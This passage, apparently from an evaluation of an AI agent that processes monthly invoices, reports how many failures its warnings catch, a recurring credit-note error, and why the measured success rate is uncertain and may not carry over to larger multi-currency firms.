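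Checking the 90 results marked with warnings would catch 42 of the 54 failures, but about one in 18 of the unmarked results would still be wrong. The credit-note problem accounts for 28% of the failures and has an error ratio of 1.5, so it is worth teaching to staff, who could do the affected months by hand.

The numbers are less exact than they look. Five runs on the same month are not independent tests, so precision depends more on the number of months than on the number of runs. The agent got 13 of the 20 larger months right every time, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. A firm with three hundred invoices in four currencies falls outside the stated conditions and would need its own trial to predict how the agent would perform.
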